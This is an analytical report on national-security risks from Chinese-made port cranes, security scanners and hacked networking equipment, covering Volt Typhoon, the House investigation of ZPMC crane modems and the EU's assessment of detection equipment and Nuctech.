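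US agencies disrupted that network of routers, known as the KV botnet, in the winter of 2023–24, but the group had already started building a replacement. *Silent Train* (2026), a report by the research arm of the American telecoms company Lumen, describes a system of hijacked devices that Lumen has watched since November 2023. Lumen has notified hundreds of victims, including organisations in energy, shipping, rail and aviation. *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the intrusions also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

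For each operation, the intruders link several hijacked devices into a chain, use it against one target, then clean up and discard it. Michael Horka, Lumen's lead researcher, told Kapko (2026, *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*) that the group can assemble a new chain in under two minutes and that a session lasts about four hours on average. Seizing devices does the group little lasting harm because, as Horka said, "There isn't one network to take down." He also cautioned that Lumen's observations are not a complete count.

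Lumen found that the group had used at least four previously unknown flaws, and probably a fifth, mainly in software that manages many devices or networks from one place. One of the products was N-central, which IT firms use to manage their customers' computers. Such software gives an intruder the same kind of reach as a maker's cloud platform.

Sources disagree about the group's aim. The 2024 advisory found its behaviour inconsistent with ordinary espionage, and industry reports at the time said that it did not copy data out. But Horka told Zetter (2026), in *Silent Train*, that the intruders had taken documents on military operations and network structures, and described their aim as both spying and pre-positioning. The targets cluster in Hawaii, California and Texas. Lumen's researchers think this supports the pre-positioning theory because US forces in the Pacific depend on bases and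 suppliers there, but the same places would also interest spies. The intruders' steps towards control systems are better evidence of planned disruption than the targets' locations are.

### What the hacking implies for equipment

Volt Typhoon makes it much more plausible that China would want to disrupt American infrastructure in a conflict. Before 2023, people who worried about Chinese cranes could only guess why Beijing would interfere with them. In *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report, Ferren, Segal and Doshi treat the motive as established, arguing that China built its hacking apparatus to gain leverage in peacetime and cause havoc in war.

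The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party said in 2024 that reports of years-long Chinese access to US infrastructure made the crane maker ZPMC's links to the party more worrying. But a government that wants access to infrastructure may get it without using equipment makers. Nobody has published evidence that Volt Typhoon worked with ZPMC or any other equipment maker.

The intrusions also show that China did not need Chinese-made equipment. Most of the companies whose products Kapko lists as compromised in the newer campaign are American, including Cisco, Netgear and Palo Alto Networks. The list also includes TP-Link, a router brand founded in China, but nothing suggests that it helped the intruders. A port that had replaced every Chinese crane but left its firewall unpatched would have been just as open to this group. The four remedies that Ferren and colleagues propose would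 all be needed whoever made the equipment: shared visibility into Chinese campaigns, higher costs for the attacker, more resilient networks and rebuilt federal capacity.

The supplier's nationality still matters, although some people conclude from these intrusions that it is a distraction. The intruders spent years of skilled work getting and hiding the kind of access that a maintenance contract provides openly. A state that could ask the maintenance company for that access would avoid most of that work, and the company's logins would look normal.

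On the other hand, China can deny using hijacked routers more easily than it can deny a backdoor in a supplier's equipment. In April 2026 CISA and agencies from several other countries warned that Chinese groups use networks of these routers because they are cheap, low-risk and "deniable", as Bloomberg Government's *US Cyber Agency Warns About China Threats in Compromised Devices* (2026) reports. A crane's maker is known, so if investigators found a deliberate backdoor in one, ports all over the world would reconsider their orders, and China would lose both the sales and the access. That is a strong reason not to use a supplier for routine spying, but it would matter much less in a war, when the sales would probably have stopped anyway.

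### China's denials and the comparison with other states

China denies state hacking in general terms. On 26 August 2026, the US Justice Department and FBI announced that they had seized internet domains used in a long hacking campaign against critical infrastructure (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). They attributed the hacking platforms to a state-sponsored group called QTFY and did not name Volt Typhoon. *China rejects US cyber smear* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said the next day that the US statement "lacks evidence". Lin said that China opposes hacking and fights it under its own laws.

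Chinese agencies also called Volt Typhoon an American fabrication in reports from 2024. Their complaint about evidence once had some force because, as Zetter notes, officials had spent years calling the group highly sophisticated while publishing few details. Lumen's report supplies many of those details. The denial also fits badly with an April 2025 Wall Street Journal report that Chinese officials, at a private meeting in Geneva, indirectly linked the intrusions to US support for Taiwan. That account depends on American sources, and the Chinese remarks were reportedly vague.

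Lin countered that the US does the same. China accuses the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, of breaking into its National Time Service Center and preparing the means to disrupt it, and Lin said Washington had never responded. Global Times' *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head* (2026) quotes Lin's call for the US to drop its "double standards". The accusation may well be true, but it would not clear China, because both governments could be pre-positioning in each other's networks.

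The comparison is stronger for suppliers. American law can compel communications companies to help with surveillance in secret, and British law lets ministers order companies to maintain the means of access. In the best-documented case of an intelligence service using an equipment maker, the CIA and its West German counterpart secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, in 1970, and for decades they read the messages of governments that used its products. The Washington Post and its European partners published the story in 2020. Many of those governments had presumably trusted the company partly because it was Swiss.

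Defenders of the distinction usually answer that companies in democracies can resist government demands. In 2016 Apple publicly refused to write software that would unlock a phone for the FBI, and argued its case in court. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same. But Crypto AG's customers had no court in which to object, and a foreign port would have no more standing in a secret American proceeding than in a Chinese one.

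The risk depends on who the customer is. China might have a reason to stop the cranes in Los Angeles during a war over Taiwan, whereas the US has little reason to stop those in Rotterdam. The US and its allies can therefore reasonably worry about Chinese suppliers even if Chinese law is not uniquely sinister. A country on good terms with both powers could sensibly reach a different conclusion, or decide to distrust both.

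### How much weight to give the country

The supplier's country matters because inspectors cannot test for intent. They can examine a crane's firmware when it arrives, but the maker can replace that firmware a year later, and the decision to include something harmful might not be made until a crisis. Which government has power over the maker is one of the few relevant things a buyer can know in advance. Good engineering cannot remove the danger of a harmful update with the maker's own valid signature, but considering the supplier's country also addresses that danger.

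Judging suppliers by nationality, though, leads to mistakes in both directions. It rules out careful companies that have done nothing wrong, and they cannot clear themselves because no audit can prove that they would refuse a future government order. It also lets through products that deserve suspicion. The SolarWinds backdoor reached its victims through an American company, and a crane from a friendly country may contain Chinese modems or software maintained by engineers in China. Governments can also misuse the test to protect their own manufacturers, and money that a port spends on replacing a sound crane cannot go towards patching its firewall.

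These errors matter less if the buyer weighs nationality together with what the equipment can do. A Chinese-made conveyor motor with no network connection gives Beijing almost nothing to exploit. But when a cloud platform can switch off a million inverters, a buyer has good reason to refuse remote control to a company that a hostile government could command, even without evidence that the company has ever misused such control.

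## Ship-to-shore cranes

Shanghai Zhenhua Heavy Industries (ZPMC), a subsidiary of the state-owned China Communications Construction Company, builds most of the world's ship-to-shore cranes. The US Maritime Administration's *Study of Cybersecurity and National Security Threats* (2024), which Congress ordered, estimated that ZPMC had 209 cranes of all types in at least 23 American ports, 30 years after it entered the US market. Two House committees that investigated the company put its share of ship-to-shore cranes in US ports at nearly 80%.

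*Quay Crane's Key Strategies* (van der Poel, 2026) traced 197 crane deliveries worldwide in 2025. Almost 70% came from ZPMC, and two other Chinese builders, HHMC and Sany, brought the Chinese share above 80%. The count draws on news reports and terminals' websites, so it misses unannounced deliveries, and ZPMC claims a larger share. Ports wait about two years for a crane, so most of these cranes were probably ordered around 2023, before American pressure on Chinese cranes had much effect.

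### How the parts work together

ZPMC makes the steel structure and assembles the crane, but the controls usually come from Switzerland's ABB, Germany's Siemens or TMEIC, a Japanese maker of industrial drives.

A lift begins when the driver moves a joystick. The programmable logic controller reads the joystick's position, checks it against the crane's sensors and calculates a speed for each motor. It sends those speeds to the drives, which are cabinets of power electronics in the equipment room at the top of the crane. A drive sets a motor's speed by changing the frequency of the current it supplies. A common type of motor, with four magnetic poles, turns at about 1,500 revolutions per minute at 50 hertz and about 750 at 25 hertz. Most cranes have four to six motors in the equipment room, according to U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command. These motors wind the steel cables that raise the load and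 pull the cabin out over the ship. Separate motors drive the whole crane along the quay.

The spreader, a frame that hangs at the end of the cables, adjusts to the length of a container and locks onto its corners. It has its own electronics, including a small computer with a screen. The controller should not hoist until sensors on the spreader show that the locks have closed.

The controller relies entirely on sensors to track the crane, its load and its surroundings. Encoders count the turns of a motor's shaft, which gives the height of the load and the position of the cabin. Load cells weigh the container. More automated cranes also use laser scanners and cameras to find the edges of containers and trucks. A false reading can therefore cause a dangerous move even if nobody has tampered with the controller's program.

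Ship-to-shore cranes can be operated from outside the cabin. On a remotely operated crane, the driver works in an office with joysticks and live video from the crane, and the commands reach the controller over the terminal's network. Many cranes also have a box of switches at the base for simple movements. A newer handheld wireless controller lets a technician on the ground take over every function of the crane and overrides the driver in the cabin. ABB makes one for ZPMC cranes. It saves technicians many trips in a slow lift, and it has security controls, but the Coast Guard had not yet tested how well they worked. Makers also sell cranes they describe as fully autonomous, though the Coast Guard knew of no American port that had bought one.

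The division of labour between ZPMC and the controls companies protects the buyer less than one might hope. Carlos Gimenez, the Florida congressman who led the House investigation, told the hearing recorded in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Port Cybersecurity* (2024) that ZPMC in most cases requires those companies to ship their parts to China, where its own engineers install them. The committees later reported that control parts had stayed in China for up to 18 months. A stay of that length is about what one would expect if a crane takes two years to arrive, so it shows that there was an opportunity for tampering but not that any took place.

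The research organisation MITRE had reached a similar view from its own 2020 study of crane operations. According to MITRE's *Chinese Technology Influence in U.S. Seaports* (2023), the builder has broad access to add or alter components during manufacture, shipment and final setup at the port. MITRE devised feasible scenarios in which an attacker could remotely access and disrupt a crane, but did not find that anyone had done so.

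### The House investigation

Two committees of the House of Representatives, one on homeland security and one on competition with China, investigated port cranes for about a year and published their findings on 12 September 2024. They sent written questions to ABB and ZPMC, read contracts between ports and ZPMC, and gathered accounts from ports and their technicians.

The committees' most important finding was that some cranes had cellular modems that ports had not requested and that their contracts did not mention. Fortune (2024), citing the Wall Street Journal, had put the number at more than a dozen that March. Matishak's *Chinese-made port cranes in US included 'backdoor' modems, House report says* reports that the modems were connected to crane computers running Linux, an operating system common in industrial devices. The committees concluded that the modems were meant to collect data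 on how the equipment was used, while port technicians understood them to be for diagnosis. Each modem could also be used to bypass the port's firewall.

At least one case dated from 2017, well before Congress took an interest. Some of the ports had declined the monitoring service that such modems support but received modems anyway.

The manufacturer may have installed the modem for an ordinary commercial reason, since it can be cheaper to fit the same hardware to every machine and sell the service separately, as carmakers do with built-in mobile connections. If so, nobody intended to spy. But the port still received a connection it had refused, and anyone who could log in through the modem could use it for something other than diagnosis.

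The committees called the modems "backdoors", but the word fits less clearly when technicians knew about them. A modem that nobody at the port knows about is clearly a hidden way in, even if its purpose is harmless, while one that the maintenance crew sees every week is hidden only from contract managers and network security staff. Both kinds are undocumented communication devices and need removing, but the second is poor evidence of a plot, because a spy would presumably prefer that the mechanics not know about it.

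The House Committee on Homeland Security's *What They Are Saying* (2024) quotes news coverage claiming that ZPMC had pushed ports to let it keep a remote connection to their cranes, and that "many cave to the pressure". A port that wants the lowest price or a generous warranty is in a weak position to refuse, especially when one company dominates the market.

The committees said ZPMC showed particular interest in West Coast cranes. This could reflect a plan to hinder American forces on their way to the Pacific, or ordinary service work, since the country's largest container ports, Los Angeles and Long Beach, are on that coast. The committees' published findings, as the press reported them, don't compare how often ZPMC asked for access per crane on each coast, which one would need to know to tell these explanations apart.

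Another complaint was that ZPMC's contracts did not forbid it from installing backdoors or altering technology in ways that would allow unauthorised access. An explicit ban would let a port reject a crane or claim damages if it found a modem it hadn't ordered, though the ban would not stop a company acting on secret orders. The Coast Guard found that the ports with the best crane security had aggressively challenged demands for remote access when negotiating their contracts.

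### How far the findings go

The committees made a claim about capability, writing that ZPMC "could, if desired, serve as a Trojan horse" (quoted in Schuler (2024), *House Committee Warns of Chinese Cranes Threat to U.S. Port Security*). They did not identify who had installed the modems or report that anyone had used one to steal data or interfere with a crane. Some of the coverage went further. The New York Post reported that a Chinese company had "installed intelligence gathering equipment on cranes", and Matishak's article opens by stating that China had placed backdoors in the cranes.

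It matters a great deal who installed the modems. ZPMC's staff could have fitted them in Shanghai, or the installer could have been a parts supplier, a local service contractor or a technician who wanted to avoid climbing the crane. Specialist firms make many of the world's spreaders, so a modem on a spreader may have come with that part. Serial numbers, purchase records and the account behind each SIM card might show who installed a particular modem.

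ZPMC had rejected the suspicions six months before the committees published their report, saying that its cranes pose no cybersecurity risk to any port (Global Times, *Shanghai-based ZPMC says cargo cranes don't pose cybersecurity risk at US ports*, 2024). That cannot be right as stated, because every networked machine of this size carries some risk, and the Coast Guard has documented many weaknesses in ZPMC's cranes.

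Staff of the Republican majorities wrote the committees' report without the Democratic members. Part of the evidence is in a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell whether it is stronger than what the public pages contain.

In classified and unclassified discussions, the Maritime Administration repeatedly asked the FBI, the armed forces, the Coast Guard and other intelligence agencies whether they knew of any foreign-made crane at a US port that someone was actively exploiting. "The answer was consistently 'no.'" It published its study in June 2024, three months before the House report, so a later discovery is possible, but the people most likely to have known of an earlier case took part in those discussions.

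The American Association of Port Authorities has made the same point several times. Its president, Cary Davis, responded to the House report by saying there had been "no known security breaches involving port equipment to date" (AJOT). The association has an interest in saying so, because its members own the cranes and would pay to replace them. However, Davis also cited sworn testimony to the same effect from Rear Admiral John Vann, then head of Coast Guard Cyber Command (The Maritime Executive, 2024).

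### What the Coast Guard found on the cranes

The Coast Guard has done most of the US government's technical work on cranes. Vann said in February 2024 that his teams had assessed or searched 92 cranes, according to FreightWaves' *US targets Chinese-made container cranes in spy crackdown*. That was a little under half of ZPMC's cranes in the country, if the Maritime Administration's estimate of 209 was right. By August 2025 the teams had spent more than 350 days on crane missions, according to the summary of *From Shanghai to the Shore* (2025), a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON.

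Most of the problems the Coast Guard's specialists found came from neglect. Computers on the cranes ran versions of Windows that Microsoft had stopped supporting years earlier, in one case in 2011. Staff shared administrator accounts, reused passwords and left default ones in place. Some cranes had a remote login service open to the public internet, and some had no proper barrier between their network and the rest of the port. The specialists wrote that, with a few exceptions, these problems closely resembled what they usually find in operational technology of any kind. The Maritime Administration similarly concluded that the earlier inspections had not revealed weaknesses unique to foreign cranes, and that the risk from cranes did not substantially outweigh the risk from other port systems.

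This counts against the idea that ZPMC's cranes are unusually badly made. It is less relevant to whether the company could misuse them, since someone with a legitimate maintenance password does not need an unusual weakness. The Maritime Administration noted that ports can configure these cranes for remote control, service and programming. Defense Daily's *Coast Guard Sees Cyber Vulnerabilities In Chinese-Built Port Cranes* reports that Vann attributed some of the vulnerabilities to the cranes' design, particularly open connections for outside monitoring and maintenance. He added that inspectors had seen no evidence of tampering or malware.

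The modems were the main exception to the usual pattern. One was on a spreader and did not appear on the electrical drawings. It connected to the Linux computer that had full control of the spreader, and it bypassed all the port's security and monitoring systems. The Coast Guard judged that an attacker could use it to disrupt or disable the spreader, probably overriding the crane's driver. The modem served no purpose in normal operation, and the port's crane no longer has it.

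The finding is serious, but it does not show control of a whole crane. A spreader that will not lock or release stops work, but other controllers run the hoist and drive motors, and the Coast Guard did not report that this modem reached them. Terminals can also replace a faulty spreader with a spare.

A Coast Guard team found this modem on a search mission, and the House committees made it public in March 2024. Their accounts therefore describe the same discovery, though it is well documented, with photographs.

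The Coast Guard found other modems in crane lifts, where they call for help if someone gets stuck. It saw no digital link from the lifts to the crane's internal systems. The number of modems is therefore a poor measure of danger unless inspectors also know what each one connects to.

By 2025 the teams had still observed no malicious activity on the cranes, but they cautioned that most missions had looked for weaknesses rather than intruders. They added that a capable intruder would probably use the crane's normal functions, which look like routine work in a network with poor logs.

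Another reason is where the teams placed their sensors. On some missions they monitored a crane's internal switch, which communicates directly with its machinery, but on others they monitored only the gateway to a network of several cranes. A sensor at the gateway would not detect data leaving a crane through its own modem. The absence of known attacks is therefore good evidence that nobody has visibly sabotaged these cranes, but much weaker evidence that nobody has copied data from one.

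### The FBI's find at Baltimore

According to news reports from September 2021, summarised by MITRE, FBI counterintelligence agents searched the *Zhen Hua 24*, a ship delivering four ZPMC cranes to the port of Baltimore. Unnamed sources in those reports said the agents had found intelligence-gathering equipment on board.

In their letter to ZPMC in early 2024, the House committees still placed the equipment "on board a vessel", as quoted in Fox Business' *Chinese crane firm denies posing security risk at US ports amid investigation*, but their final report that September placed it "near or on" the cranes and dated the find to February 2021. Either one of the dates is wrong or there were two finds, and the public record doesn't show which.

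The location matters because listening equipment on a ship might be used to observe an American harbour only until the ship leaves, while the same equipment inside a crane could go on working for decades. Nobody has published a description of the device, a photograph or a criminal charge, so it is impossible to judge what it could do or whether ZPMC knew about it. If the reports are accurate, the episode supports the view that Chinese intelligence was interested in American ports, but it does not show that a crane arrived with a spying device inside it.

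### What crane data could reveal

A crane with container-reading cameras records each container's number, the time it moved and often its weight. The number identifies the container but not its contents. In March 2023 the port association argued that even modern cranes "can't track the origin, destination, or nature of the cargo", according to Offshore Energy's *AAPA says no evidence of China's ship-to-shore cranes being used*.

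The association is right about a crane on its own, but someone who also has a database of shipments can look the number up. This is why LOGINK, a Chinese state-owned logistics platform, causes concern. Companies use it for free to exchange shipping documents, locate cargo and compare freight prices. In April 2022 the International Port Community Systems Association, a body for operators of ports' data-sharing systems, agreed to work with LOGINK on a network that MITRE expected to give China access to data from 70 ports and 10 airports.

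Suppose the crane's record shows that a certain container left a ship at ten past two and weighed 22 tonnes. LOGINK might show that the same container belongs to a particular company's shipment of vehicle parts. By matching the two records, an analyst can learn when the parts arrived. One such match is almost useless, but thousands over a year could show how much a port can handle, which customers depend on it and what an unusual week looks like.

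Military cargo is the main concern. The US armed forces have designated some commercial ports as Strategic Seaports, which must be ready to make space for the military at as little as 48 hours' notice. MITRE counted ZPMC cranes at ten of these ports. It also warned that LOGINK could let the Chinese government track military shipments on commercial vessels. A sudden run of heavy containers from an army supplier might give China early warning of a deployment.

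It is less clear how much the cranes would add to what China already knows. Chinese companies own or run terminals in about 100 ports in 60 countries, according to MITRE, and Chinese shipping lines hold the documents for the cargo they carry. Either source provides more information than a crane's camera. The cranes would be most useful for spying on cargo that passes through American terminals not run by Chinese companies, on ships not operated by Chinese lines. Even there, the pictures usually go to ABB or another outside vendor for reading, so ZPMC or the Chinese state would need a separate way to obtain them. MITRE described an opportunity to combine the two kinds of data but did not report a case in which anyone had done so.

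### What a stoppage would cost

No one has shut down a port through its cranes, but intruders and malware have stopped ports in other ways. Three cases illustrate the scale.

| Case | What failed | How long | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk, June 2017 | Office and terminal computers worldwide, after the NotPetya malware spread | About ten days to rebuild the network | Losses of $250–300 million, by the company's estimate |
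| Nagoya, July 2023 | The system that manages the port's container terminals, after a ransomware attack | About two and a half days | Japan's largest port by cargo volume |
| DP World Australia, November 2023 | Truck gates at four ports, after the company cut its internet connection to contain an intruder | About three days | Some 30,000 stranded containers; the company handles about 40% of Australia's container trade |

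In each of these cases the cranes were undamaged. Maersk's terminals lost their records of where each container was. In Australia ships could still unload for a time, but trucks could not collect the containers, so the terminals filled up. Containers move through a port in a series of steps, and an attacker needs to disrupt only one of them. The cranes are a harder target than most of the other steps because each crane has its own settings.

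The Maersk case is the most relevant to supplier risk because it shows that a supplier's update can stop ports even when the supplier has nothing to do with shipping. Intruders broke into a company that made Ukrainian accounting software, and an update to that software carried NotPetya, which destroyed data, to its first victims. The malware then spread far beyond Ukraine. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The SolarWinds intruders later used a similar route to spy.

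Van der Poel's figures allow a rough estimate of the disruption that losing cranes alone could cause. The 197 cranes delivered in 2025 added capacity for about 35 million standard 20-foot containers a year, or about 500 per crane per day. A terminal that lost ten cranes for three days would fail to move up to 15,000 standard containers, a disruption comparable to those in the table. If all 209 ZPMC cranes in the United States stopped at once, the country would lose capacity for roughly 100,000 containers a day. That is an upper limit, since not all of those cranes handle containers and few work at full capacity. Nobody has shown that a single command could reach them all.

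The length of a stoppage would matter more than the number of containers affected on the first day. The stoppages in the table were fairly short because they affected computers and networks rather than machinery. A terminal with clean backups could probably recover from ransomware on its crane computers about as quickly. If an attacker damaged motors or drives, the terminal would need spare parts, and a replacement crane could take two years to arrive. In its 2020 study, MITRE concluded that ports needed to prepare better for this by keeping spare control equipment and software backups.

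Everyday intrusions are still the more likely cause of the next stoppage. Murray (2026) wrote in *High-tech boardings and old-school threats* that the biggest threats Coast Guard teams found at American ports in 2025 were often as basic as a phishing email. U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command's *Cyber Command Releases Fifth Annual Cyber Trends and Insights* (2026) lists among its lessons that a terminal operating system is only as secure as its configuration. A port could remove every undocumented modem from its cranes and still have to close its gates because an office employee opened a malicious attachment.

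## Security scanners at airports, ports and borders

Unlike cranes, scanners show what is inside a container. Someone who tampers with one could let a bomb or a drug shipment through, and someone who copies its data could learn what a country imports and how its officers inspect them.

### From X-rays to an alarm

In an airport baggage scanner, an X-ray tube sends a thin, fan-shaped beam across a conveyor belt, and a row of detectors on the far side measures how much of the beam gets through the bag. Each set of measurements gives one narrow strip of the picture. The belt moves the bag forward slightly, the detectors measure again, and a computer joins the strips into an image.

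Thick or dense objects absorb more of the beam. For X-rays of a single energy, the rule is:

I = I₀ × e^(−μx)

Here I₀ is the intensity entering the object, I is the intensity leaving it, x is the thickness, and μ depends on the material and the energy of the X-rays. At 100 kiloelectronvolts, which is within a baggage scanner's range, about 5% of the X-rays pass through one centimetre of iron and about 18% through ten centimetres of water. In a plain grey image, seventeen centimetres of water would look the same as one centimetre of iron.

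Most scanners solve this by measuring at two energies. Taking the logarithm of the rule gives ln(I₀/I) = μx, and dividing the low-energy result by the high-energy one cancels the thickness:

R = ln(I₀/I) at low energy ÷ ln(I₀/I) at high energy = μ(low) ÷ μ(high)

R depends only on the material. Between 60 and 100 kiloelectronvolts, R is about 1.2 for water and 3.2 for iron. Software uses R to colour the image, usually orange for organic materials, blue for metals and green for things in between. Chocolate and plastic explosive are both organic, so both appear orange. Real beams contain many energies and objects overlap in a suitcase, so the result is less precise than the formula would give.

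Newer airport machines use computed tomography, as hospital CT scanners do. An X-ray tube and detectors circle the bag, and a computer combines views from many angles to calculate the density at each point inside. Software groups neighbouring points into objects and compares each object with the range of densities typical of explosives. A match sets off the alarm, and an officer studies the image or opens the bag. A wider range catches more explosives but also flags more harmless items, such as cheese. Anyone who can alter these ranges could make the machine miss a particular material while its images still look normal.

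Cargo scanners need X-rays of several million electronvolts because a loaded container would block the much weaker beam of a baggage scanner. They also depend more on the officer, who compares the image with the declared goods and looks for anything that doesn't fit, such as a dense block in a load of bananas. Radiation portal monitors count the radiation coming from a passing vehicle and emit no X-rays themselves.

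### What the data could reveal

A scanner can store each image with the time, any alarm and the officer's decision. An X-ray image of a suitcase reveals little about its owner unless someone links it to a passenger through the bag's tag. Similarly, a container's image is more informative when combined with the container's number and manifest, the list of goods the shipper declared.

The most sensitive information may be about the checks themselves. The NIS Cooperation Group considers data on how the EU carries out customs controls strategically valuable. A smuggler with thousands of scan images and the decision on each could work out which loads officers tend to open. The group also reports a general concern in the United States and Canada that a manufacturer might secretly send screening data to its foreign headquarters, though it cites no case of this happening. Such data could help the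 manufacturer against competitors or expose weaknesses at checkpoints.

Some equipment collects personal data directly. Nuctech, the Chinese company at the centre of the European dispute, also makes devices that can recognise faces, take body temperatures and read identity cards or tickets, according to SecurityWeek. Airport equipment may also connect to the departure control systems that airlines use to check in passengers. The NIS Cooperation Group considers such connections highly vulnerable, and cites published flaws in biometric door-entry devices that could let an intruder steal fingerprints or add an unauthorised user. Officials were still evaluating those devices when the group wrote.

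### The EU's assessment

The NIS Cooperation Group's assessment of detection equipment is dated 30 January 2026. It worked with the European Commission, ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency), and customs and aviation security specialists. The group carried out the assessment under Article 22 of the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, which lets it examine a whole supply chain, including non-technical matters such as a foreign government's influence over a supplier.

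National experts identified 13 ways the equipment could fail or be misused. They rated each for impact and likelihood and gave their reasons. Delegates then discussed the ratings at a workshop and afterwards. The table lists the 13 from highest to lowest risk, calculated as impact multiplied by likelihood.

| Rank | Risk | Main reasons for the rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dependence on one or a few manufacturers | Little choice on the market; worsens all the other risks |
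| 2 | Misuse of authorised access during installation or maintenance | The technician already has permission to reach the machine |
| 3 | Malware | Serious harm to data; a USB stick could bring it in |
| 4 | Technical failure, including faulty updates | Repairs can be expensive and depend on the manufacturer |
| 5 | Entry through the scanner to other systems | Serious for connected machines, less likely for stand-alone ones |
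| 6 | Unauthorised surveillance of sites and systems | Cameras, firewalls and staff screening reduce the likelihood |
| 7 | Unauthorised physical tampering | Same impact as misuse of authorised access, but much less likely |
| 8 | Missing access controls | Uneven enforcement, especially in ports |
| 9 | Weather and other natural hazards | Rare, apart from heavy rain and extreme temperatures |
| 10 | Denial of service | Staff can inspect by hand or reroute traffic |
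| 11 | Mixed hardware and software versions | Difficult maintenance; flaws may go unnoticed |
| 12 | Failure in a connected network | Staff can disconnect the scanner |
| 13 | Mistakes by untrained staff | Moderate impact; operators receive training and certification |

The experts rated most of the risks as unlikely but most of the impacts as substantial. Even a "moderate" impact, the lowest they gave, could have severe consequences for the organisation affected and cause some harm to others.

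The low likelihood ratings are based on the assumption that present safeguards stay in place. They are much less useful for judging what a government might do with a supplier's access in a crisis.

The gap between the second and seventh risks is due entirely to how likely each one is. Locks and passwords keep strangers out, but many customs administrations let suppliers connect remotely without supervision.

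Dependence came first because a customs office with few suppliers to choose from may have to buy from one it distrusts. It would then have to keep relying on that supplier, since no EU customs administration can repair its own machines. The group says a few non-EU manufacturers dominate the market, though not all non-EU manufacturers are Chinese. Smiths Detection, for example, is British, and Rapiscan is American. EU research funding has helped new European companies get started, but the dominant firms have quickly absorbed them.

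The experts ranked ordinary breakdowns fourth, ahead of hackers using a scanner to enter other systems. But the assessment's conclusions list the hacking scenario among the highest risks and omit breakdowns. Anyone who reads only the conclusions will get a more sinister picture than the ranking supports.

The assessment describes no case of a manufacturer using a scanner to spy on or sabotage a customer. Its two clearest examples of malicious intrusion took place at customs premises, where the intruders were trying to recover seized drugs.

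The group made seven recommendations, none of them binding:

1. Make detection equipment more resilient and improve its cybersecurity.
2. Revise how administrations handle maintenance, repairs and upgrades.
3. Agree common EU security protocols.
4. Apply the measures in the NIS Cooperation Group's *EU ICT Supply Chain Security Toolbox* (2026), including those on high-risk suppliers.
5. Share information about threats.
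6. Put security requirements into public tenders and buy jointly more often.
7. Develop European screening technology.

These are broad, as the group acknowledges, and they set no deadlines. The second could help fairly soon, because a customs office can start supervising remote sessions without replacing any scanners. The last would take much longer, and it could fail again if foreign competitors keep buying the new companies.

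### Stand-alone machines and the Customs Data Hub

The experts considered running scanners without a network connection one of the most effective safeguards. An outsider cannot send commands to such a scanner or use it to reach the customs database. To tamper with 50 of them, an attacker would need access to each one, or to the software or parts that all 50 receive.

But "stand-alone" can be misleading, because most customs administrations allow remote maintenance, which requires a network. Many of these scanners are probably separate from other customs systems, which protects the customs database from the scanner, but the manufacturer can still reach them at least some of the time. An administration that relies on stand-alone use should check whether the maintenance connection is off between visits.

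The experts agreed that isolating scanners also makes customs controls much less effective at detection. With a connected scanner, software can show the manifest next to the image, and a specialist at another port can give a second opinion. Larger airports have connected their machines so that staff can manage settings, maintenance and monitoring from one place.

The planned EU Customs Data Hub would push customs administrations in the same direction. Companies would submit their import data once, through a single interface, and authorities across the EU would pool and analyse it in real time. The European Commission's original 2023 proposal would open the hub to online retail shipments in 2028 and to other trade in stages over the following decade.

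At present, a false result from one port's scanner mostly affects the goods passing through that port. If the hub used scan results to decide which shipments to check elsewhere, the same error could affect decisions in other countries. An intruder who got into the hub through a scanner might also reach much more data than any one port holds.

Some EU governments buy scanners from suppliers that others consider high-risk. If countries connected their scanners through the hub, one that had refused to buy a supplier's machines could also end up relying on their results. Aviation already has a similar problem. The group warns that foreign partners might restrict flights or cargo screened by compromised equipment. The low likelihood ratings depend heavily on scanners being isolated, so the EU would need to repeat the assessment as countries connect them.

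### What it costs to work by hand

The group ranked denial of service only tenth, partly because staff can switch to manual inspection. An airport outage in September 2025 showed how expensive manual work can be, although that outage affected check-in rather than scanners.

The outage began on the evening of 19 September, when a ransomware attack hit MUSE, a system from the American company Collins Aerospace that lets airlines share check-in desks and boarding gates. It affected several large airports, including Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin. The European Commission's *2025 Annual Report on the Implementation of Regulation (EC) N° 300/2008* (2026) says that the affected airports had to process passengers manually, which led to long queues, delays and cancellations. Brussels Airport, still processing passengers manually, asked airlines to cancel nearly 140 of the 276 departures planned for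 Monday, 22 September, three days after the attack.

Scanning would be harder to replace than check-in. An employee can write out a boarding pass, but without an X-ray machine, officers usually have to search suitcases by hand. If a scanner handles 180 bags an hour and a hand search takes three minutes, nine officers would have to work without a break to match that one machine. Few airports have that many trained people in reserve.

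Customs offices have more flexibility because they normally scan only some of the containers that arrive. If a scanner fails, officers can inspect fewer containers and let the rest pass. This avoids queues, but more smuggled goods get through. An attacker who wants to smuggle something might prefer this kind of failure because it attracts less attention.

### Nuctech's owners and its customers

Most of the European argument about Chinese scanners concerns Nuctech. The state-owned China National Nuclear Corporation controls Nuctech's parent company, Tsinghua Tongfang, according to the European Commission's *Summary notice concerning the initiation of an in-depth investigation in case FS.100068* (2026). The corporation answers to the Chinese government commission that manages state companies. Tsinghua Tongfang is also listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, which is why some reports call Nuctech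 partly state-owned.

NTD's *China Tells Companies Not to Comply With EU's Probe Into Nuctech* (2026) names Hu Haifeng, the son of former Chinese leader Hu Jintao, among Nuctech's founders. NTD is strongly hostile to the Chinese Communist Party. Even if this is correct, the ownership chain is better evidence of state control today than a family tie from decades ago.

Nuctech sells body and luggage scanners to airports and ports in more than 170 countries, according to Dunya News. In 2022, Kinetz reported for the Associated Press in *Security scanners across Europe tied to China govt, military* that the company had made deep inroads in Europe despite years of exclusion from the United States, with devices in 26 of the 27 EU countries.

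That count was hard to compile because Nuctech would not confirm its customers and public procurement databases were incomplete. Associated Press' *Security scanners linked to Chinese government military* also relied on parliamentary testimony and leaked messages from one of Nuctech's competitors. A competitor has an interest in bad publicity for Nuctech, though that doesn't make the sales records wrong. The lack of a public list is itself a security problem, because officials who don't know where a supplier's machines are cannot judge how many would fail together.

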